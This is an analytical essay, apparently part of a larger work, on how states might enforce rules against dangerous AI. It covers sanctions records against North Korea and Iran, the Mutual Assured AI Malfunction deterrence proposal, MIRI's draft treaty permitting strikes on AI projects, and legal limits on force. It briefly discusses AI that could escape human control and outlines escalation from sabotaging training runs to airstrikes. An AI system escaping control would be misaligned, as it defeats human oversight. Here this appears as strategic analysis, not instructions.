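China has begun writing its own AI export controls. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that a draft published on 16 October would restrict 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

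The draft Chinese rules would cover a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. They also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promise simpler licensing for open-source exports. If North Korea's chatbot runs on Alibaba's Qwen, its developers could keep using the published version without breaking the rules.

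## What sanctions have achieved

Withholding chips limits a state's capabilities, but governments usually want sanctions to change its decisions. Biersteker (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, separates three aims of sanctions: to coerce a state into changing its conduct, to constrain it by making forbidden activities more expensive, and to signal to the state and to onlookers that it has broken a rule. One measure can serve all three aims. Suppose a government trains a forbidden AI model and other countries stop selling it chips. The ban might not persuade the government to delete the model, but it could slow the next one and discourage a neighbour from trying the same thing.

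### Counting successes

*How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, reports that UN sanctions coerced their targets 10% of the time, although nearly 60% of the resolutions aimed mainly to coerce. Sanctions constrained their targets or sent an effective signal 27% of the time. The figures come from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and officials that Biersteker helps to direct. The group studied UN sanctions in 23 conflicts from 1991 to 2014 and divided them into 63 episodes, starting a new one when the measures or their purpose changed. It counted an episode as effective if the UN largely got what it wanted and the sanctions clearly contributed.

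The best-known study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers sanctions by any country and examines 174 cases from 1914 to 2000. It counts a case as a success if the country imposing sanctions got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially to that result. About a third of the cases met both conditions. An update, Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, extends the count to 2014 and finds almost the same success rate.

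Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked an earlier edition of the study, which had found 40 successes in 115 cases. He rejected 35 of the 40. In 18, force or the threat of force had decided the outcome. In 8, he found no evidence that the target had given in. Another 6 were not really economic sanctions, and 3 were unclear.

| Study | Sample | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 174 cases, 1914–2000 | about a third |
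| Hufbauer's update | 224 episodes, 1914–2014 | 76 (34%) |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | 5 (4%) |
| Targeted Sanctions Consortium, all aims | 63 UN episodes, 1991–2014 | 22% on average |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Pape measured what sanctions achieve alone, while Hufbauer and colleagues also credited sanctions that worked alongside force. Some scholars go further and count sanctions as a partial success if they merely harm the target. Pape objects that sanctions could then never fail. A government that has ruled out force should expect results closer to Pape's figure. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) puts the academic consensus at a success rate of about 40%, with success meaning only "some meaningful behavioral change", which is a fairly low bar.

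The averages are also too optimistic for North Korea and Iran. In Hufbauer's data, sanctions succeeded 46% of the time when the two sides had been on cordial terms and 18% when they had been hostile. They succeeded against 47% of democracies but only 27% of autocracies, whose rulers can shift the hardship onto people without power. Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that sanctions worked almost half the time when trade between the two sides exceeded 10% of the target's economy, but the United States has almost no trade with North Korea to cut off.

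Sanctions may also work too slowly for AI. The sanctions that Hufbauer counted as successful took 4.4 years on average. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, it would fall by a factor of about 125 in that time. By the time a state gave in, it might be able to train the forbidden model on a cluster too small for anyone to notice.

### States that never start

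All these counts leave out the states that the threat of sanctions deterred. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this hides most of what sanctions have achieved against the spread of nuclear weapons. He uses country statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions cases, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. From the late 1970s, American laws made sanctions against would-be nuclear states a credible threat. Miller finds that this threat deterred states that depended on the United States for trade or protection, but sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way.

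Counting only the sanctions that were imposed distorts the record. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States, and the threat of sanctions deters fourteen of them. The other six go ahead and suffer sanctions, and one of them then gives up. The success rate of the imposed sanctions is one in six, although the policy stopped fifteen of the twenty governments.

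States that depend on the United States often also have an American promise of defence, which is itself a reason not to want a bomb. Miller's comparison over time partly answers this objection, because dependent states became less likely to seek weapons after the laws changed, and many had been under American protection long before. His thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014), adds an exception to the rule: a threat can stop an existing programme if the state is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

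An AI rule would probably work similarly. The United Arab Emirates and South Korea can afford large clusters and rely on American chips and military protection, so a threat of sanctions could well deter them from training a forbidden model. North Korea and Iran are the kind of insulated states that Miller expects to go ahead despite the threat.

### UN sanctions on North Korea

The Security Council passed ten resolutions imposing sanctions on North Korea between October 2006 and December 2017, in response to six nuclear tests and many missile launches. The early resolutions mainly targeted weapons, luxury goods, and particular people and companies. Those passed in 2016 and 2017 targeted the whole economy. They banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, and ordered all countries to send North Korean workers home by December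 2019.

China enforced the trade bans for a time, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018. But the sanctions failed to coerce the government into giving up its weapons. In April 2026 the head of the IAEA put its arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026). The sanctions may have slowed the weapons program, but nobody knows how many warheads North Korea would have built without them.

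From 2009 a UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. It published twenty reports before Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, with China abstaining. Russia said it wanted the Council to review the sanctions regularly instead of leaving them in place indefinitely. Eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work. The MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), says instead that Russia cast the veto because the panel had started to investigate North Korean arms shipments to Russia.

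Russia's opponents make this accusation, but the timing supports it. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) says that in 2024 Russian ships carried up to 9 million rounds of North Korean ammunition, that North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles, and that Russia supplied North Korea with far more refined oil than the UN cap allows. Russia had voted for all ten UN sanctions resolutions on North Korea.

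North Korea rejects the MSMT altogether. In January 2026 its UN mission called the team's activities "illegal", said it was "recklessly formed" outside the UN, and dismissed its findings on hacking as "a fabricated story based on imagination" (Kim, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*). By September North Korea was calling the MSMT a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). In October the foreign ministry said that sanctions would "never work" and that Western governments could not prove they were effective (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*).

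The charge of illegality is weak, because no rule stops governments from publishing what they know about breaches of binding resolutions. But the MSMT is outside the UN. Much of its evidence comes from its members' own governments, and outsiders cannot check all of it. Security Council Report notes that some Council members seem to give the MSMT less authority than they gave the panel. The MSMT's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* says that its eleven member states want the panel back.

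### Stolen cryptocurrency and overseas workers

North Korea has replaced much of its lost trade with theft. Its hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion from January to September 2025, including $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in a single theft, according to MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The 2024 total includes only thefts that MSMT members could attribute to North Korea with high certainty. The US government later put the total for 2025 above $2 billion (O'Kane, 2026, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*).

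North Koreans also take remote programming jobs under false identities. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* gives typical earnings of $3,500 to $10,000 a month. The MSMT counts 1,000 to 1,500 such workers in China, so that group alone would earn between $42 million and $180 million a year.

Many more work in factories and on building sites. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, in at least 17 countries, more than six years after the deadline for sending them home. Some build military drones in Russia. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90% of the workers' wages and made an estimated $450 million to $800 million from overseas labour in 2025.

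North Korea took in roughly $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion from theft and overseas labour in 2025, before money launderers took their cut. Its recorded exports in 2016, before the harshest sanctions, were worth about $2.8 billion. The sanctions therefore changed how it earns foreign money more than how much it earns.

The cryptocurrency North Korea stole in 2025 could in principle pay for about 40,000 H100s with their servers. The country would still need a seller and a way to get the chips across its border, and its army has other uses for the money. But lack of money is probably not the main reason it has no large AI cluster.

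Enforcement depends heavily on China. The MSMT found that North Koreans had laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks, and some of its members had given Beijing much of the evidence in 2024. 38 North praises the MSMT's unusually detailed research but criticizes it for listing laundering methods without showing which middlemen matter most. A small country with few investigators would not know which ones to investigate first.

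In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on eight North Koreans and two Russians over the fraudulent IT jobs (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*), and Australia and the European Union announced their own. The EU then opened an office to coordinate its sanctions, including those on North Korea (Sokolin, 2026, *EU establishes new sanctions office targeting Russia, North Korea*). The UN's sanctions committee still exists, but its only reported action that November was to amend one entry on its list (Mr. Sanctions, 2026, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List*).

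Cambodia seized three ships carrying North Korean cargo, according to an American memorandum described in *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (Kim, 2026). Seizing a ship takes something away from North Korea, so it does much more than freezing the American assets of people who probably have none, though a freeze does warn banks and employers not to deal with them.

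### Oil, banks and the 2015 deal with Iran

The Security Council imposed four rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, but American and European measures against its oil and banks hurt more. In 2012 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that did business with Iran's central bank, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, disconnected many Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half between 2011 and 2013.

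In 2014 Hufbauer graded the sanctions on Iran a "marginal failure" because Iran had not given up its nuclear ambitions, although economic misery had helped a relative moderate, Hassan Rouhani, win the presidency and had led him to negotiate. A year later Iran accepted strict limits on its programme. Biersteker reports that the promise to suspend sanctions is widely thought to have played an important part in the talks. Eric Lorber, replying to Hufbauer, adds that sabotage and cyber operations were also slowing the programme. The sanctions achieved a compromise, since the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

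After the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million. They recovered to around 1.5 million by 2024, with most of the oil going to small Chinese refineries. The sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy, but its nuclear programme grew far beyond the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal.

### Snapback

The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal lifted the UN sanctions but included a way to restore them, known as snapback:

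1. A party to the deal tells the Council that Iran has seriously broken its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return.

Russia and China could not veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran, because the sanctions would resume unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure to restore them on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months also got four votes, and the sanctions resumed on 28 September.

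Russia and China say this had no legal effect. They argue that the Europeans had broken their own promises of sanctions relief and had not gone through the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans reply that they started that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were obvious. Russia, China and Iran also say the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025.

Snapback therefore avoided a veto but could not make two permanent members enforce the restored sanctions, and one of those members buys most of Iran's oil. Snapback's effect on trade is hard to measure because American sanctions had already driven away most Western companies and because Iran was at war with the United States by March 2026.

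An AI treaty could use a similar procedure, with penalties that take effect unless the Council votes to stop them. The United States and China would have to give up part of their veto in advance. They might accept this for penalties on other countries, but are unlikely to accept it for penalties on themselves.

### The cost to civilians

Laudati and Pesaran (2023) used newspaper coverage to measure the intensity of sanctions on Iran over about three decades. They estimate that the economy grew by about 3% a year but could have grown by 4 to 5% without sanctions. Over thirty years, the extra growth would have made the economy between a third and three-quarters larger. They also found that sanctions harmed employment and schooling, especially for women and girls.

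Medicine is supposed to be exempt from sanctions, but Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that banks and companies often refused legal sales to Iran for fear of American penalties, and that Iranians with rare diseases had trouble getting treatment. North Korea has a similar problem, because the UN ban on machinery and metal goods forces aid agencies to seek exemptions for some medical equipment. China and Russia cite humanitarian harm when they call for easing the sanctions.

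Because broad sanctions caused suffering in Iraq in the 1990s, the UN aimed later sanctions at particular people, companies and goods. Biersteker found that these targeted sanctions did less damage but still had harmful humanitarian effects in 39% of episodes. Corruption and crime increased in 69% of episodes, and authoritarian rule grew stronger in 54%.

### When relief is not credible

A threat of sanctions works only if a state believes it can avoid them by complying. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) argues that the United States has badly damaged that belief. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes but remained under sanctions until the United States invaded. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions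 on Iran while Iran was complying with the nuclear deal.

This exposes a gap in the compliance formula, d × f × L + B ≥ G, which assumes that a state escapes punishment if it complies. If there is a chance *p* that the punishment comes anyway, the condition becomes

(d × f − p) × L + B ≥ G.

In the earlier example, with d and f at 0.6, L at 30, G at 10 and no reward, the left side was 10.8, which is more than G, so the state complied. If the state has a one-in-ten chance of being punished even when it complies, the left side falls to (0.36 − 0.1) × 30 = 7.8, which is less than G, so the state breaks the rule. Miller suggests involving Congress earlier so that a deal survives a change of president, and delivering the promised benefits quickly.

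### Penalties for breaking an AI rule

Sanctions for breaking an AI rule could target chips, online accounts, researchers or foreign suppliers.

| Target | Penalty | Effect on North Korea | Effect on Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | ban on sales | already in force | already in force in the United States; China could still sell |
| Cloud and model accounts | suppliers close accounts and check customers | small; users already need false names | greater, but mostly on ordinary users |
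| Researchers | travel bans, asset freezes, an end to joint work | small; few work with foreigners | considerable, including on opponents of the government |
| Foreign suppliers | loss of access to American banks and customers | depends on Chinese and Russian middlemen | depends mainly on Chinese companies |

Closing accounts is quick and easy, but it can affect the wrong people. In 2019 GitHub, an American website where programmers share code, restricted users in Iran to comply with American sanctions. The restrictions inconvenienced students and small companies, while a government laboratory could have opened an account through someone abroad. GitHub restored full service in 2021 after getting a licence.

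Penalties on researchers would need to target a narrow group, such as the managers of a banned training run. A ban on all Iranian computer scientists would punish people who had nothing to do with the run. It would also cut off their contact with foreigners, through which outsiders learn about Iranian work and insiders might report a violation.

For a state already under heavy sanctions, L includes only the additional loss. Suppose the worst possible sanctions would cause North Korea a loss of 30, and existing ones already cause a loss of 27. New sanctions could then add at most 3. With d and f both at 0.6, the expected punishment is about 1, far too little to outweigh a gain of 10.

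China and Russia can make the most serious remaining threats. China supplies North Korea with crude oil through a pipeline that it could close, and Russia could stop delivering refined oil. China could also stop buying oil from Iran. The United States and its allies can still seize stolen cryptocurrency and intercept shipments, but their main remaining option is to offer sanctions relief. Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out that failed sanctions can still be useful because lifting them can serve as a reward. North Korea would have to believe that the relief would last, and after Iran's experience it has good reason to doubt that.

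### Secondary sanctions on suppliers

Secondary sanctions penalize firms or banks in third countries that deal with the sanctioned state. They are the United States' main way to pressure suppliers that its own trade bans do not reach. Many European and Asian companies left Iran after the Treasury made them choose, as Lorber describes, between doing business there and doing business in American financial markets.

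European companies left Iran again after 2018 because they had far more to lose in America, even though the European Union forbade them to obey the American sanctions. Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before it closed in 2023.

The threat of American sanctions is weaker against a company with little American business. In 2012 the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun from the American financial system for handling Iranian payments. The bank had few American customers to lose, so it kept processing payments for Iranian oil, which let larger Chinese banks stay out of the trade. A broker who sets up a company for a single shipment of chips has even less to lose, because he can close it and open another.

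A large supplier is vulnerable to sanctions, but punishing it can be very expensive. Cutting off one of China's biggest banks could disrupt trade and lending around the world, including in the United States. China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. China then announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in November the United States suspended its new rule for a year. Each dispute also gives other countries a reason to build payment systems that avoid the dollar, which would weaken later threats of sanctions.

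For AI, secondary sanctions are probably most useful against medium-sized companies, such as cloud providers, server resellers and satellite firms, that sell to sanctioned states but also want Western customers. The American sanctions of May 2026 on Chang Guang and The Earth Eye are an early test. They could make other Chinese satellite companies more careful about selling to Iran, but they came almost two years after TEE-01B went into orbit.

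## Sabotage and military strikes

Because sanctions may come too late to stop a dangerous AI project, some researchers want governments to be ready to stop it by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in 2023 that countries backing a moratorium on frontier AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Since then, one group has described how rival powers could deter each other by threatening sabotage, and MIRI has drafted a treaty article that permits attacks.

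### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if a rival were building AI that could dominate a great power or escape everyone's control, the great power would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If both sides expect this, neither has much to gain from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

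The trigger is a state's bid for a "strategic monopoly" on power through AI. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. The response would escalate in steps:

1. covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run;
2. open cyberattacks;
3. physical attacks on data centres;
4. wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI.

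The early steps give the rival a chance to back down. *Superintelligence Strategy* denies that it advocates attacking AI facilities and says it only analyses a situation that may soon exist. But it also recommends that states develop cyberattacks that can disable threatening projects, which partly undermines the denial.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage could therefore deter a state even if nobody could prove who did it.

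*Superintelligence Strategy* has a separate nonproliferation policy for "rogue actors", which is mostly about terrorists. The policy would keep AI chips away from them and stop developers from publishing models that could help to make biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. The paper suggests measuring progress on deterrence by the number of unknown software flaws that could cripple a major AI project, and progress on nonproliferation partly by the number of advanced chips whose location is unknown. Nonproliferation suits North Korea better than deterrence does, because the country has no known frontier AI project to sabotage.

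### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft treaty would explicitly permit states to attack. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the rules in Article XII. Any party may take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. These actions include hacking, seizing chips and bombing. The article covers states that never joined the treaty or have left it.

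No council has to approve an attack in advance, so each government judges its own evidence. The draft's definitions also make that evidence easier to find, because they assume that any unauthorised training beyond the draft's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An attacker would need to show only that a large enough training run was happening, not what the developer intended.

The draft does set limits:

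- Except in emergencies, the attacker must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.
- The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical".
- The attacker may not use it to change a government or take territory.
- The attacker must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop.

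Other parties promise not to retaliate. An executive council reviews the attack afterwards and can call for sanctions if the attack broke the rules. In the website's version, the council has fifteen members and decides by majority. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both agree, so either could block a finding against itself.

The draft also requires states to register the locations of their larger clusters. Inspectors need this information, but attackers could also use it to choose targets. After the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites, a government might reasonably hesitate to provide it under a treaty that permits bombing.

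### Red lines, delays and escalation

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, thinks nobody could say when a rival had crossed the red line. AI systems take over research from people gradually, so a developer could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack. Abecassis also thinks the plan is circular, because its supporters hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspection, but without inspection a government can't tell when to carry out the threat.

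Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is enough time to act, because most projections say AI that takes over AI research would need months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think a vague line can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a military response, and nobody has taken the grid down. However, a laboratory could hand its research over to AI without outsiders noticing, while everyone would notice a blackout.

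Even successful sabotage may only cause a delay, because developers can restart a training run from the last good checkpoint. Destroying hardware does more, but it has to destroy a lot. If a run needs 100 days and an attacker keeps a share *x* of the chips out of action, then

length of the run = 100 ÷ (1 − *x*) days.

Losing 11% of the chips extends the run to 112 days. To add six months, the attacker would have to keep about 64% of the chips disabled.

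Such attacks would be difficult against a superpower. Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Developers could also spread training over many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from the AI race. They are probably right about the largest data centres for now, but smaller clusters are easier to hide.

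Stolen copies of AI models are another problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI laboratories would have to be weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage projects, but strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups. North Korea's hackers are very skilled, so they may also be able to break into a laboratory that American or Chinese spies can enter. Sabotaging the laboratory afterwards would not remove a copy that North Korea had already stolen.

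Mazarr worries most about escalation. He and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may start a war over a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway, and that agreed steps and better communication would reduce it. Their reply is fair if leaders already believe that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. If they don't, a doctrine that encourages them to prepare attacks could create some of the danger itself.

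Leaders' beliefs about AI strongly affect whether they would attack. A RAND study quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430* finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect advanced AI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack but also less likely to take the danger seriously.

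Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tries to put a number on all this. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together,

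0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how many things have to go right.

Several RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI systems and the industries behind them more resilient, and the study Clark quotes suggests dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity. But dispersed data centres are harder to inspect, so a country that protected itself this way would make a treaty harder to verify.

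### The record against nuclear programmes

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, so there is some evidence of what force achieves.

| Attack | What it destroyed or damaged | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | a French-built reactor that had not started up | disputed | began a secret enrichment programme |
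| Israel on a Syrian reactor, September 2007 | a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help | apparently permanent | denied everything and cleared the site |
| Stuxnet on Iran's Natanz plant, discovered 2010 | about 1,000 centrifuges | almost none to two years | replaced them and kept enriching |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and facilities at Isfahan | a few months to two years | fired missiles at Israel and an American base, then suspended cooperation with inspectors |
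| The United States and Israel on Iran, from February 2026 | further damage to nuclear sites | uncertain while the uranium is missing | struck American bases in the region |

Scholars still disagree about Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel's defenders argue that Saddam Hussein wanted plutonium from the reactor and that, because of the attack, he had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the job easier.

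The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the Osirak attack backfired. Before it, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm plan. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam ordered a secret programme with far more money and staff, and by 1991 it was close to success. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the bombing could have closed one route to a bomb while making Saddam more determined to find another. The 1991 war and the inspections after it, rather than the Osirak attack, eventually stopped Iraq.

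The attack in Syria worked. Syria had one reactor and no other known way to make plutonium, and its president, Bashar al-Assad, preferred to pretend that nothing had happened. Israel said nothing publicly for more than ten years, so Assad could avoid retaliating without losing face. The MIRI draft would rule out this kind of silence, because it requires the attacker to publish an explanation as soon as security permits.

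Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. It is the closest precedent for sabotaging a data centre. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran produced more enriched uranium per day in 2010 than in 2009. American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on the websites of American banks, which some analysts saw as revenge.

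Estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme varied by source. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. But WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that eight months later he gave stopping an Iranian bomb as a major reason for going to war.

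In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities since June 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* describes satellite images, first reported by CNN, that seemed to show repairs at Parchin, a military site, and at the tunnels of Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz. It reports no repairs at the main sites, Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz, which is consistent with Grossi's account.

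Bombing seems to have stopped Iran's known enrichment, at least for now. But Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that experts warn Iran may still have its highly enriched uranium, which inspectors have been unable to check.

### Why North Korea is different

The United States seriously considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, when North Korea had at most one or two nuclear weapons. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first ninety days. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and about half of South Korea's population lives in or around the city. The crisis ended in negotiations.

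An attack would be much riskier now. North Korea has dozens of warheads and has tested missiles that could probably reach the United States. A law it passed in 2022 allows it to use nuclear weapons first if it believes that an attack on its leaders or important strategic targets is imminent. It also signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024. No government is likely to accept these risks to destroy a computer cluster.

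Hacking carries less risk, but North Korea's computers are hard to reach. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against the North Korean nuclear programme around the time of the attack on Iran. The attempt failed because the Americans could not get the software into the isolated computers that ran the programme.

Nuclear weapons protect the leading AI powers in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that China and the United States both have them. Military strikes are therefore realistic mainly against states without nuclear weapons, such as Iran, and none of those states is close to training frontier AI.

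### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. MAIM depends on threats, so it has a legal problem even if nobody carries them out. The law on cyberattacks is less clear. Many lawyers would count one that wrecks machinery as force. One that only corrupts a training run might not qualify, but it could still violate the other state's sovereignty.

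The Security Council can authorise force, subject to the veto. Otherwise, the main exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States disagree about how early that right begins:

- On the strictest reading, a state must wait until an attack has started.
- Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack. They often cite a formula from an 1837 incident between Britain and the United States, which requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".
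- Preventive self-defence goes further and allows force against a danger that might develop later. Few governments accept it as a general rule.

Israel said its attack on Osirak was self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it. The reaction to the Syrian strike was muted, partly because neither Israel nor Syria wanted to discuss it. In June 2025 the United States told the Council it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Iran's deputy ambassador told the Council in October 2026 that the United States and Israel were waging "wars of aggression", according to WGAU.

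An AI training run is even less like an armed attack than a uranium plant is. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, so sabotaging it would be self-defence. The MIRI draft also invokes Article 51, on the ground that superintelligence could arrive too fast for anyone to wait. This argument might persuade governments that already believe one training run could kill everyone, but it stretches present law a long way. It would also let any state bomb a rival's laboratory based on its own forecast.

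A treaty could not easily fix this. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's duties to the UN override its other treaty obligations. The parties to MIRI's draft could promise not to treat attacks on each other as aggression, but that promise would not bind North Korea if it stayed out. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls for clear international norms on when AI infrastructure is a legitimate target, but none currently exist.

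### What there is to hit

A large data centre is a good target for bombing because it is immobile, hard to hide, and often has cooling equipment and power connections in the open. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that armed forces will keep lists of important data centres, as they did of airfields and missile silos in the Cold War. A sanctioned state that lost 10,000 H100s might need years to replace them.

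A data center used for a banned AI project may also serve banks and hospitals, so an attack on it could hurt many people who have nothing to do with the project. To work, the strike also has to come before the developers finish training the model and copy it elsewhere.

A downloaded model is a hopeless target. Suppose a government keeps copies in ten places and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is

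0.9^10 ≈ 35%,

and with fifty copies it falls to about 0.5%. Even complete success would achieve little, because the government could download the model again. The two servers that run it would fit in a cupboard at a university or a ministry, and replacing them would cost less than many of the missiles an attacker might fire at them.

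## Universal treaty, coalition, or agreement among suppliers

Bombing is useless against a downloaded model, so much depends on how many governments accept a rule and whether those that refuse can make it fail for everyone else. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett points out that countries' efforts add up differently for different problems. Every country that burns less coal makes the air a little cleaner, but smallpox remained a threat to everyone until health workers stopped it in the last affected country, Somalia, in 1977.

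AI in nuclear command is more like the coal. Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 0.1% chance per year of launching a missile because of a faulty AI warning, which makes about 0.9% in total. If five of them adopt a rule that cuts their own risk to a tenth, the total is

5 × 0.01% + 4 × 0.1% = 0.45%.

The rule halves the danger even if North Korea ignores it.

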